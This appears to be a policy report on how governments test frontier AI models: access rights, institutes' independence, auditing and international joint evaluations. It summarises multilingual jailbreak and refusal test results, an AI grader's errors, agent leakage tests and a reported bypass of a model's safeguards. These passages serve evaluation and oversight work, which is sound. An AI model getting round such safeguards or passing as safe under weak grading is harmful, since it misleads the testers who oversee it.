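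That same June, the Commerce Department used export controls to cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, as RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* recounts. This showed developers what could happen if they fell out with the administration, so its requests are hard to refuse. In October President Trump's new AI task force went further and said that developers must report security incidents. Voluntary access therefore works differently for CAISI than for the UK institute, because the US government can put pressure on the companies and the UK government mostly can't.

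The European Union's AI Office already has most of the powers that British campaigners want. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can demand documents and information from the developer of a general-purpose model. If these aren't enough to judge whether the developer is obeying the law, the office can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a serious risk that could affect the whole Union, for example after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. It may appoint outside experts and require access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

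Under Article 93, the office can then require a developer to reduce a risk, and it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that refuses access or supplies false information faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these penalties, so the powers are too new to have much of a record.

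The EU AI Office has no general right to test every model before release, and it must meet the conditions in Article 92 of the AI Act before it can evaluate one. The act mostly doesn't apply to the research and testing a developer does before putting a model on the market. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks once a model's training passes a set amount of computing, which gives the office a warning but not a copy to test. European law therefore gives the office strong powers after a problem appears, but the UK institute's voluntary agreements have sometimes given that institute a better view of models in the weeks before launch.

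### Three designs

Governments can leave an institute to negotiate with developers, give it a legal right to test, or combine it with a regulator.

| Design | How it gets the model | Who can stop a release | Closest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary tester | By agreement | The developer | UK institute; CAISI |
| Tester with legal access | By a duty on developers to share | A minister or separate regulator, if the law allows | Proposed in Britain |
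| Tester and regulator in one | By legal demand | The same body | EU AI Office |

The Ada Lovelace Institute's regulator could fit either of the last two rows. If it asked the UK institute to do its testing, the two jobs would stay separate. If it hired testers of its own, it would look more like the EU AI Office, and the UK would have two teams doing similar work.

### Candour and speed

Companies may tell a tester that can't punish them things they wouldn't tell a regulator. OpenAI showed the UK institute unfinished safeguards, partly because both sides wanted to find the weaknesses. If a bad result could have led to a fine, the company's lawyers would probably have wanted to check each document first. American aviation addresses this problem by letting pilots report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names. The aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise an accidental breach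 that a pilot reported within ten days.

That scheme protects people who come forward, but airlines that hide their faults still need to be inspected. Voluntary testing has the same limitation, because the companies that share most are likely to be those with the least to hide or the most confidence in their safeguards. A legal minimum for access would reach the other companies. It might also lead careful companies to share only what is required, although the law could discourage this by guaranteeing that the institute won't pass on what they volunteer unless there is an immediate danger. Nobody has tried this combination with frontier models, so we can only guess how it would affect candour.

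How quickly an institute can test a model depends mostly on when its access begins. If a developer finished a model on 1 March, began using it internally that day and released it to the public on 1 June, an institute with voluntary access two weeks before launch could start testing on 18 May. A regulator whose powers begin when the model goes on sale could start on 1 June. If the law required developers to share a model once their own staff began to rely on it, testers could start on 1 March, three months before the public release.

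If testers start earlier, they may have to repeat some of the work, because the model could change several times before June. They would also be handling an unreleased model, which developers are most afraid of losing. An institute could manage both problems by running a short set of tests on the early version at the company and saving the rest for the finished product.

A legal right to access can also be slow to enforce. A two-month court dispute with a developer would use up most of the time between March and June. The law could require access during the dispute and let the court restrict what the institute does with the results. It would also have to specify the kind and timing of access, or a reluctant company could comply by offering an ordinary chat window the day before launch. Under a good voluntary agreement, the two sides may settle such details by phone in an afternoon. An institute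 with legal powers should therefore still try to agree on terms first and use its powers only if talks fail.

### Expertise and conflicting roles

Cavanaugh and Camilleri call technical staff the UK institute's most critical asset and warn against overstretching them. A new regulator with its own laboratory would compete with the institute for the same specialists. It could avoid much of this competition by ordering tests from the institute and employing a smaller technical team to question the results. That team would still need to be large enough to spot a bad test, or the regulator would just be approving the institute's opinions.

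A body that both tests and regulates can act on its findings without relying on another office to follow them up. If its staff discover that a model helps to plan an attack, the same organisation can demand changes the next day. This would address the Ada Lovelace Institute's complaint that Britain has separated knowledge from action. A separate regulator could address it nearly as well if the law required the institute to report serious findings and the regulator to respond within a few days.

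Combining testing and regulation in one body has its own drawbacks. A body that has allowed a release has a reason to play down a flaw it missed, since publishing the flaw would expose its mistake. Its tests would also become evidence in legal disputes. An imprecise pass rate can justify a private warning, but in a dispute a company's lawyers would argue about it for months. Testers might then choose simple measurements that they can defend in court over newer ones that reveal more.

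A separate regulator could also supervise the institute's own testing, which the UK institute's July incident showed can endanger the public. It could inspect the institute's precautions as it would a company's, whereas a combined body would have to inspect itself. This and the risk to candour make a separate regulator the better design for a country that already has a strong institute. A country starting with twenty specialists may have to put them all in one body and keep decisions about releases with a minister.

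### Reach over foreign developers

Most leading developers are based in the United States or China. The Commons committee admits that this puts them outside Britain's jurisdiction, which weakens any British power to compel access. Britain still has some leverage over companies with offices and customers there. The European Union relies on the same kind of leverage, since the AI Act covers any developer that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. But the EU market is several times the size of Britain's, so a developer would be more reluctant to leave it.

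Smith fears that companies will respond to new rules by keeping their best models out of Britain, and cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. The difference is consistent with stricter rules causing delays. But it doesn't establish how much a duty to share models with testers would add, because other laws and ordinary commercial decisions also affect where companies launch, and the British 7% arose while testing was voluntary. Still, the danger is real, because the UK has no assured access to the most advanced systems, as the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) reports.

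Open-weight models are easier to test but harder to control. The institute has no practical way to make a Chinese developer share a model before publishing the weights, and after publication it is too late to halt the release. Britain could still forbid an electricity company from using the model, and the October clause may help here because it works through the essential service.

A British right of access would not have settled the dispute of September 2026 by itself, though it could have given a company a legal reason to refuse the White House's request, which had no legal force. If the United States banned the export instead, the company couldn't obey both governments and would almost certainly obey Washington, which can stop it from doing business at home. Britain would need an agreement with Washington for that case, perhaps one that lets CAISI test first but guarantees the UK institute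 a copy some weeks before launch.

Such agreements would also have to cover what happens to the results. Telecompaper reports that the British bill would restrict international information sharing to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Kenya belong to the International Network but to none of these groups. If the restriction covers information that Britain compels a developer to provide, these four countries' institutes might learn less about a dangerous model than if the developer had shared the information voluntarily.

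## Where should an institute sit in government, and what protects its independence?

An institute's independence evidently depends on more than its formal place in government. The British and American institutes both belong to departments that are supposed to help industry grow. Britain's is part of the science department itself, while the American one, CAISI, answers to the Commerce Department through NIST, a measurement agency with a reputation for staying out of politics. This arrangement formally gave CAISI more protection from ministers, but in practice it has had less. In April 2026, ABC News reports, the US government hired a director for CAISI and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and CAISI stopped publishing its test results. Over the same year, the UK institute published embarrassing findings about AI companies and about its own work.

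### Five placements

| Placement | Example | What it gives | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry | UK | Quick decisions, direct access to ministers and security agencies | Ministers can change its work or hold back a result |
| Measurement and standards agency | US | Scientific reputation, specialists already on the staff | Ordinary government pay, slower procedures, little secret work |
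| Public technology agency | Japan | Distance from any single minister, links with industry | Slower agreement, less influence at the top |
| Regulator | EU | Legal powers over companies | Slow hiring, more guarded companies |
| Research consortium | France, Canada | Experienced scientists from the start, academic freedom | Divided responsibility, uneven security clearance |

An institute inside a ministry can act quickly because one minister can approve an unusual salary or a new team without persuading another organisation. Its vetted staff can also work closely with the intelligence agencies. When the UK institute's directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in November 2026, he made the letter public the next day, but another prime minister could have kept it private. The science secretary is also responsible for getting businesses to adopt AI, and may not welcome a report that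 discourages them from doing so.

The argument for putting an institute in a standards agency is that such agencies already have experience with evaluation. Brookings points out that NIST has evaluated facial recognition software since 2017. Developers submit their algorithms voluntarily, and NIST ranks them by how accurately they identify people of different sexes, ages and racial backgrounds, which helps buyers choose. This is a good precedent for comparing products but a weaker one for testing dangerous abilities, because such a ranking gives an attacker nothing useful, whereas the details of a successful test of an AI model's biological weapons abilities might. CAISI leaves most classified work to other agencies, so it needs good relations with them.

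Japan's institute has its office in the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body outside the ministries that also works on cybersecurity and runs examinations for IT specialists. Several ministries jointly direct the institute, which makes it harder for any one minister to use it for their own purposes but also slows decisions.

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, which hires slowly and wants a strong European AI industry. The Office's powers make it less dependent on companies' goodwill than the other bodies are, but they don't make it independent of the Commission's political aims.

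France and Canada rely on existing laboratories. The French institute, formed in early 2025, links the national centres for computer science and measurement with the cybersecurity agency and a government team of digital experts. It is not a separate legal entity, and the prime minister's defence and security secretariat helps to coordinate it, which makes secret work easier. Canada's industry department runs its institute, while the National Research Council and CIFAR, a research charity, organise much of the science. A consortium can start with experts whom a ministry would need a year to recruit. But if a company offers a model less than two weeks before release, someone has to persuade several laboratory directors to interrupt other projects.

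A government has good reason to put its institute in a ministry if it mainly wants early warnings and secret tests, or in a standards agency if it mainly wants trusted measurements. In either place, someone has to decide who can dismiss the director and who approves publication.

### What a law can protect

An institute has statutory footing when an act of the legislature establishes it or sets its remit or powers. The UK institute has none. Ministers created it by their own decision and could close it the same way. In 2025, without a vote in Parliament, they renamed it and removed bias and freedom of speech from its work.

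Britain already gives firmer protection to one small expert body, the Office for Budget Responsibility, which forecasts the public finances. Ministers set it up in 2010, and Parliament put it into law the following year. The act gives the office a right to information from government, discretion over how it does its work and a duty to publish its forecasts. Chancellors often dislike the forecasts but can't block their publication. They also need the consent of a parliamentary committee to appoint the office's head. A similar act could protect an AI safety institute from ministers without giving it any power over companies, such as the power to make developers share their models.

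A law can also do harm if it is too detailed. An act written in 2023 might have listed chatbots and chemical weapons but not AI agents that attack third parties during a test. Legislators can avoid this by specifying the institute's purpose and protections in law and leaving the choice of tests to its staff.

In March 2025, when the American institute existed only on a temporary basis, Brookings advised Congress to authorise it permanently and staff it with well-paid, nonpartisan technical experts. Paying them well is the easier part, because a law can exempt their posts from normal salary limits. Keeping them nonpartisan would require rules on how the government chooses a director and on what grounds it may remove one. Congress has less freedom than Parliament to restrict dismissals, because the Supreme Court has limited how far a law can protect officials from being dismissed by the president.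 Congress can still require the government to give it reasons for removing a director, and such a requirement would have made the events of April 2026 more awkward.

### The bills to put CAISI into law

A bill to establish the institute in law, as Brookings advised, passed its first committee on 25 June 2026. The House science committee voted for it unanimously, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Its sponsor, the Californian Republican Jay Obernolte, had also tried to do this in 2024. The bill would rename the institute the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032.

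An authorisation sets the amount Congress intends to allow, but a separate spending law must provide the money each year. For 2026, Congress provided up to $10 million. Even $20 million would be about a quarter of the UK institute's budget. Obernolte called his own bill's figure "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right amount. He also proposed and withdrew an amendment to remove a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. The committee chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher figure but did not want the dispute over money to endanger the bill.

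A second route through Congress is more ambitious and more controversial. In June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would put CAISI and other programmes into law and override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). The 269-page draft would also require OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind to be audited twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours of its release. Almost nobody on the science committee objected to giving CAISI a legal basis, so combining that with an override of state laws puts an uncontroversial measure at risk.

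Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan safety bill in September, according to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. It was not clear whether the bill would cover CAISI.

Obernolte's bill has had no reported action since the committee vote in June. If it has not become law when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, about a month from now, it will lapse and its supporters will have to start again.

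### The White House moves closer

President Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members. The task force will consult AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, according to *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Associated Press, 2026). It does not replace CAISI's testing, but it changes who directs CAISI and who hears the results first.

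Eight days later, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, ABC News carried an Associated Press report in which two former officials said the government had asked CAISI's officials to report informally to a White House office. CAISI is still legally part of the Commerce Department, so Commerce officials may now be answering to Congress for work that White House officials direct.

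This shift began before the task force. According to Reuters, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage CAISI about six months earlier. In June, Hsiao (2026) wrote in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. The ban apparently had exceptions, since CAISI and the UK institute published their joint evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July.

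The executive order of June 2026 on voluntary previews had also given the security agencies a larger part in testing. The National Security Agency (NSA) is to assess new models against a secret benchmark and decide which ones count as frontier models, according to heise's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*. Developers who join the voluntary scheme can ask in advance how the agency is likely to classify a model. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, explains that the government gets up to 30 days with a frontier model before the developer gives it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14. The final version also added the commerce secretary to the officials who must be consulted, so CAISI's department kept a role.

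There are good reasons to involve the NSA, which has secret knowledge and computer specialists that CAISI lacks, and a secret benchmark is harder to game. But the secrecy extends well beyond the test questions. The White House finished its framework for testing models in August but did not publish it, CBS News reports in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Its cyber office later refused to release key documents to the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, despite an agreement that followed a freedom-of-information lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The government could publish rules about who tests a model, and when, without helping an attacker.

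Supporters of the move expect CAISI to gain prominence and perhaps money, which is plausible for a tiny office that has struggled to get either. ABC News reports that critics worry officials might alter or mute its findings in deference to the technology industry. Nobody has shown that this has happened, but CAISI no longer publishes results, so outsiders would be unlikely to notice if it did.

The task force may affect CAISI's work on standards even more than its testing. According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), it is to carry out an accord between the White House and six leading developers, and Clayton may let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards. Clayton knows this arrangement well from his years as chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises a self-regulatory body for stockbrokers. That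 body works because a regulator with legal powers oversees it, and an AI version would have no such regulator. CAISI could supply the measurements and check the industry's standards, or the companies could bypass it.

Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to Clayton and Kratsios on 13 October that CAISI needed the budget and expertise to keep up with new models. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* also records their request for independent testing at the Energy Department's national laboratories and by qualified private testers. Having several testers would make it harder for one political appointee to suppress an unwelcome result.

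### How companies can influence an institute

Regulatory capture occurs when a public body comes to serve the industry it is supposed to oversee. The UK institute and CAISI don't regulate anyone, so capture there would be harder to see than a regulator cancelling a fine. Even without being bribed, staff might choose an easier test, delay publishing until after a launch, or describe a serious flaw in mild language.

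Voluntary access gives companies their most obvious influence over an institute. An institute that fears losing access to a company's next model may soften its report on the current one, even if the company never asks it to. The UK institute's harsh reports on models from OpenAI and Anthropic are good evidence that it has not been captured in this way, but not proof, because readers can't know which reports staff decided not to write. The institute could discourage companies from refusing access by regularly publishing a list of the models it asked for, when it got each one and what kind of access it had.

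Staff who move between companies and government pose another risk to independence. An institute needs people who have built frontier models, and nearly all of them have worked for the companies it tests. Suppose a researcher joins the UK institute with $2 million of shares in a former employer. A bad test result that cut the share price by 5% would cost that researcher $100,000, about half a year's pay at the top of the institute's usual range. Selling the shares removes that problem, but the researcher may still have friends at the company or hope to work there again.

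Gifts can also create dependence, including the model credits that OpenAI and Anthropic offered to Britain's new biosecurity laboratory. If companies help pay for public testing, a compulsory levy set by a formula in law would be safer, because a company couldn't withdraw it after a bad report. ABC News reports that OpenAI has urged American policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. This may be because companies value competent testers, or because they prefer a friendly voluntary body to a regulator. Either way, money that Congress approves from general taxation leaves CAISI less indebted to OpenAI than a gift would.

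Companies can also influence what the public reads. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) find in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outside assessments based on private information usually depend on individually negotiated contracts with terms the public rarely sees. Developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. The paper is mainly about private assessors, but a government tester that relies on voluntary access has to negotiate over the same things.

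### Remedies and their costs

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. An institute could publish its agreements with developers, leaving out security details, and disclose any gifts and its senior staff's financial interests. A developer that had obtained a veto over publication would then have to defend it in public. Disclosure alone doesn't stop anyone from acting on a conflict of interest, though.

Stricter rules can prevent some conflicts of interest but make hiring harder. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for auditors who move to or from the industry. A researcher who could not return to a company for two years after leaving an institute might never join it. A narrower rule would prevent most conflicts while deterring fewer recruits. New recruits would sell their shares and stay away from tests of their former employer's models for a year, and anyone negotiating for a job with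 a developer would stop working on its models at once. In a very small institute, even this rule could exclude the best specialist from a test. That person might then answer technical questions but take no part in the conclusions.

Outside scientific review addresses errors as well as bias, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers a model. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) rates the FDA's oversight of AI medical devices as strong on accountability, partly because the agency publishes summaries of its decisions and hears from expert advisory committees in public. Rost considers a body accountable when outsiders can observe what it does, a competent forum can make it explain itself, and that forum can impose consequences.

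By that definition, CAISI has a problem at the first step. The UK institute does better because it publishes a good deal and its staff answer questions from parliamentary committees, but those committees can't reopen a test or remove a director. A standing panel of scientists could examine a few evaluations each year, including unpublished ones, and publish its opinion of them. Some members would need security clearance, and none should depend on the same developers for their income. The income condition would rule out many of the best-qualified people, so the panel should include statisticians and security researchers from outside AI.

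A duty to publish is the strongest protection against pressure from ministers and companies, because staff can point to the law when somebody asks them to stay silent. The law could require a summary of every completed evaluation within, say, 60 days of a model's release. Staff would leave out instructions for an attack, but they would have to disclose the omission and explain it. If a whole result had to stay secret, they would report it to a committee of legislators with security clearance, like the one Britain already has for its intelligence agencies.

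While access remains voluntary, the duty would lead some developers to share less, because they would know that a summary would follow. But a fixed rule is easier to accept than a decision to expose one company, because it treats every company alike. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a set of proposals for strengthening the June order, argues that decisions about powerful AI should not rest entirely on "institutional faith". That principle applies to a government's tests as much as to a company's.

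### Private auditors under public supervision

Governments could also leave much of the checking to private auditing firms and supervise those firms. *Frontier AI Auditing* sets out this option in the most detail. It defines an audit as a third party's rigorous check of a developer's safety and security claims, with deep and secure access to non-public information. Auditors would also judge the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards.

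An audit can check things that testing a model can't. If a developer claims that no employee acting alone can copy a model's weights, an auditor would read the access logs, interview engineers and try to make a copy. Sending the model questions wouldn't show whether the claim is true. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally. They are concerned with misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

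The paper proposes four levels of assurance. Level 1 matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. Level 2, the near-term goal for the most advanced developers, gives auditors more access to private information and relies less on the company's statements. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, so for now a clean audit would mean only that the auditors found no serious problem in what they could see. An audit's conclusions would also expire when an important assumption behind them stopped being true, for example if the developer changed the model.

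Private auditors can be captured too, because the company being audited usually pays them. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding huge debts. Congress responded in 2002 by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects and disciplines auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a similar non-profit "auditor of auditors" for AI. It could withdraw accreditation, and its standards would need final approval from the government. They also want auditors to disclose financial ties, contracts to be standardised so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and an urgent search for other ways to pay auditors.

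These are sensible safeguards, and a private market could grow faster than a government office with a hiring cap. But the proposal depends on companies having strong reasons to take part. The paper suggests that governments require audits of the AI they buy and that insurers take audits into account. A developer with plenty of private customers could still refuse to be audited. Several contributors also work for organisations that test or insure AI systems, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, and could gain from a market in audits. The paper notes that contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it.

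The state would still have to do some work itself, including tests that depend on secret knowledge about weapons. Only a government can compel a developer to accept an audit or act on a bad result. A Chinese company that publishes its weights has no reason to hire an American or British auditor, so a public institute would have to test such models itself. Ministers would still need their own specialists to read the auditors' reports.

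An AI safety institute could make the auditors more reliable by repeating some of their tests without warning. If it rechecked one audit in ten at random, a firm that had wrongly approved five models would have about a 41% chance of having at least one of them rechecked. If it rechecked one in five, the chance would rise to 67%. The institute would need the same access as the auditor, so a government that wants these checks has to guarantee that access in the audit contracts or the law.

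## What should a country without leading AI developers build?

Most governments have no frontier AI developer in their country and little influence over those abroad. A company in San Francisco gains little by giving a dozen civil servants access to an unreleased model when their country provides a tiny share of its revenue. People in that country still use the company's models, often in languages that get less testing.

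A country without leading AI developers could build a full testing institute, run a small one that adapts other people's tests, specialise in one field, share a regional body with its neighbours, or rely on an ally.

### The options and who has tried them

Singapore shows that a country can have a full testing institute without a frontier developer. It gave the job to an existing research centre, which CFG thought could be more bureaucratic than starting afresh, but by 2024 the centre had already attacked a frontier model to look for weaknesses. In autumn 2024, CSIS found that the more established institutes employed about 20 to 30 people, most of them technical. A country that can recruit that many specialists can design its own tests, though it still has to persuade foreign companies to let it run them on unreleased models.

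A country with fewer specialists can adapt tests that others have published. In October 2024 CSIS could not tell whether Australia would set up an institute, but a few months later Australian researchers were running part of an international test in Mandarin. According to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), the researchers drew on five outside organisations, including the national science agency and a university. Free software such as Britain's Inspect also helps, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several national institutes already use it. The French institute advises starting from the decision a test will inform, which suits an institute that adapts existing tests. But such an institute learns of a new danger only after someone else has thought to test for it.

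Kenya comes closest to specialising in one field. For an international test of AI agents in July 2025, its researchers built new tasks about fraud, impersonation and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords). *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found that only one other member, apart from the test's leaders, contributed new tasks. A small team can become very good at a subject like this and exchange its results for other institutes' work. The team's minister will eventually ask about biological weapons, so the team also needs somebody who can read other people's reports critically.

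Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recommends more regional cooperation among countries with limited access and resources. Six countries with five specialists each could do little separately, but a joint body of thirty would be as large as a typical institute in 2024. The EU AI Office, the most developed regional body, also has legal powers over developers and the backing of a large market. Without these, a regional body would have more staff but would still depend on developers' voluntary cooperation. Its members would also have to agree on pay, languages and who may see secret results.

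Relying on an ally is the cheapest option, and rich countries do it too. Adan and colleagues found no record of Canada running a model in any of the three joint tests it took part in, so other institutes apparently ran the models for it. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) advises Britain to negotiate with other governments for guaranteed access to frontier AI instead of depending on commercial contracts. A smaller country needs such a guarantee even more but has less to offer in return.

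Most countries can combine options. A team of ten could adapt published tests, specialise in testing for fraud in the country's own languages, and leave weapons tests to an ally that has the secret information needed to run them.

### The International Network and its joint tests

Institutes share most of this work through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In Seoul in May 2024, governments agreed to create the network, and they launched it in San Francisco on 21 November. The *Mission Statement* (2024) it issued that day describes its members as technical organisations. Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul agreement and seemed likely to join, but Kenya became the tenth member instead. The members are nine countries and the European Union, and none is from Latin America or South Asia.

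In December 2025 the network's members met in San Diego and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "AI Safety Institutes" from the name. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the new name as a sign of a stronger focus on measurement. Britain became the network's coordinator.

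By then the members had completed three joint tests. Britain, Singapore and the United States led a pilot in November 2024. Its report included results in Swahili and Yoruba, although Adan and colleagues found no record of an African role in analysing them.

The second test, in February 2025, examined whether models that refuse harmful requests in English also refuse them in other languages. Singapore's institute led the work, according to *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026). The members chose two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and ten languages: English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Singapore ran both models in every language, a third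 AI model graded the answers, and people at the participating institutes checked the grades.

On average, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%. Acceptable answers were slightly less common in most other languages than in English, but the gap was never more than about 10 to 15%. Protection against jailbreaks was weakest, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model handled only about half of the attempts acceptably. Surprisingly, both models did worse on privacy in English than in their best other language.

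The AI grader's errors may matter more than these scores. Its grades differed from the human graders' on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones, often because a model gave a warning and then the harmful advice anyway. These disagreement rates are as large as the gaps between languages, so an institute that relied on the automatic grades could easily rank the languages wrongly. The human grades are also uncertain, since most languages had few graders and the results came from a single run.

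The July 2025 test covered agents in nine languages. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, Britain led those on cybersecurity, and the United States did not take part. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that the organisers used two AI graders this time to get a second reading. Adan and colleagues report that automatic grading was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. They found no later joint test by the whole Network.

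Since then the members have worked mostly on written guidance about methods, and agents are the next subject. Smaller groups can still run tests together. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), the Singaporean and South Korean institutes followed up a finding from the agent test. They gave agents 12 routine tasks, such as helping a new employee get started, to see whether they would leak confidential information when nobody was attacking them. Each institute built its own version of the test.

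### What became of the advice to the Network

Shortly before the San Francisco meeting, CSIS gave the Network nine recommendations, in work supported by Microsoft. CSIS wanted the United States to lead, partly because the Network's practices would mainly affect American companies.

| Advice of October 2024 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Start with a few achievable projects, then agree on common test methods | Three joint tests, then a guide to methods in July 2026 |
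| Publish a statement of goals | Published in November 2024 |
| Have results for the Paris summit of February 2025 | The multilingual test came out that month |
| Meet about every six months | Seven months passed between the San Diego and Seoul meetings |
| Give mature institutes more of the work and let others specialise | Singapore and Britain led; Kenya contributed fraud tasks |
| Keep the AI summits as the main venue | The San Diego and Seoul meetings took place beside research conferences |
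| Give the biggest contributors the most say, with the US earning the lead | Britain coordinates |
| Offer technical expertise that other international bodies lack | The Network narrowed its focus to measurement |
| Admit countries that can contribute, and form partnerships with other bodies | The same ten members in July 2026 |

The members followed most of this advice, though they might have done much of it anyway. They departed from it most clearly in leadership and membership. The United States missed the third joint test but has not left the network. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* sets out the members' agreed practices on a US government website.

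CSIS warned that a larger Network would find it harder to agree, and suggested that applicants first show they have something to contribute. The agent test is a good reason to admit more countries. Two of the three languages in which automatic grading worked worst, Hindi and Telugu, are Indian, and India is not a member. An Indian institute could contribute fluent graders even if it had never tested a frontier model. The Network could invite such a country to join a single test before deciding on membership.

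### Should institutes divide the work?

Araujo, Fort and Guest warned in 2024 that similar institutes would duplicate one another's work. CSIS hoped that members would avoid this by coordinating who does what. If ten institutes each write a test of whether a model can explain how to grow a virus, most of that effort is wasted, because the model has the same capabilities in every country.

Deliberate repetition is more useful. In the multilingual test, Japan and Australia each reran the prompts in one language on their own systems to see whether the computing set-up affected the results. Repetition can also take little work, because a second institute doesn't have to repeat everything. If a grading fault affects one task in ten, a random check of 30 tasks has about a 96% chance of including at least one faulty grade.

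Some tests also have to fit local law and manners. One prompt in the multilingual test was meant to test whether a model would help somebody infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's poem "The Waste Land". Canada's institute, which graded the Cantonese answers with Hong Kong immigrants in Canada in mind, pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. A model that helped would have done nothing wrong there. Vij and colleagues report that models answering in French, Japanese, Korean or Farsi tended to avoid blunt refusals, which speakers would find impolite. A grader that looks for "I can't help with that" would miss many refusals in these languages.

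Testing for fraud also depends on local knowledge. A fraudster in Nairobi has to imitate the payment services and officials that Kenyans trust, and a tester in London may not know what a convincing imitation looks like. It therefore makes sense for countries to share software and tests of general knowledge, repeat a sample of the important results, and leave tests of language, law and fraud to local testers.

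Adan and colleagues raise the more serious objection that a division of labour can leave the same few institutes in charge. They looked at who designed each joint test and who ran the models, and found that the leaders always did both. Kenya moved from grading answers to designing tasks, but there is no record that it ran a model, and its tasks were scored with Singapore's and Britain's methods. A country in that position can't repeat a test when a new model comes out or investigate a danger that doesn't interest the leaders.

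The same paper examined twelve African evaluation projects and found that evaluators who controlled a test's design were at most partly independent unless they also controlled the computing, data and funding. The paper acknowledges that this follows partly from its definition of independence, which includes being able to run and repeat tests. It is also unclear from the records whether Kenya and Canada wanted a bigger role. The paper proposes that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the test. This is still reasonable, and with open-weight models it requires almost nothing extra from the leaders.

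### When an ally withdraws access

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to disable both models for everyone to be sure of complying. The order gave no details of the security concern behind it. Anthropic understood that officials had heard of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, and it argued that other public models could find the same minor flaws without a bypass.

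According to Chatham House, the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to selected American organisations on 26 June. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still arranging access to Mythos 5 for foreign partners.

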